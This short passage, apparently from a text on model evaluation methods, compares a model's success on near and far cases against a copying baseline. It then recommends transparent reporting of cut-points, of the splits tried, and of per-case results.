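Unlike the success rates alone, the baseline shows that copying could account for many of the near successes but hardly any of the far ones, where the model beats the baseline by 41 points. So the model can do much more than copy, although its success rate falls by almost half from near cases to far ones.

The evaluator should state under the table which measure and cut-points they used, when they chose them, and how many other splits they tried. A second table should split the near and far cases by difficulty. Publishing the result and closeness score for every case would let readers try other cut-points and calculate the overall score for their own mix of cases.
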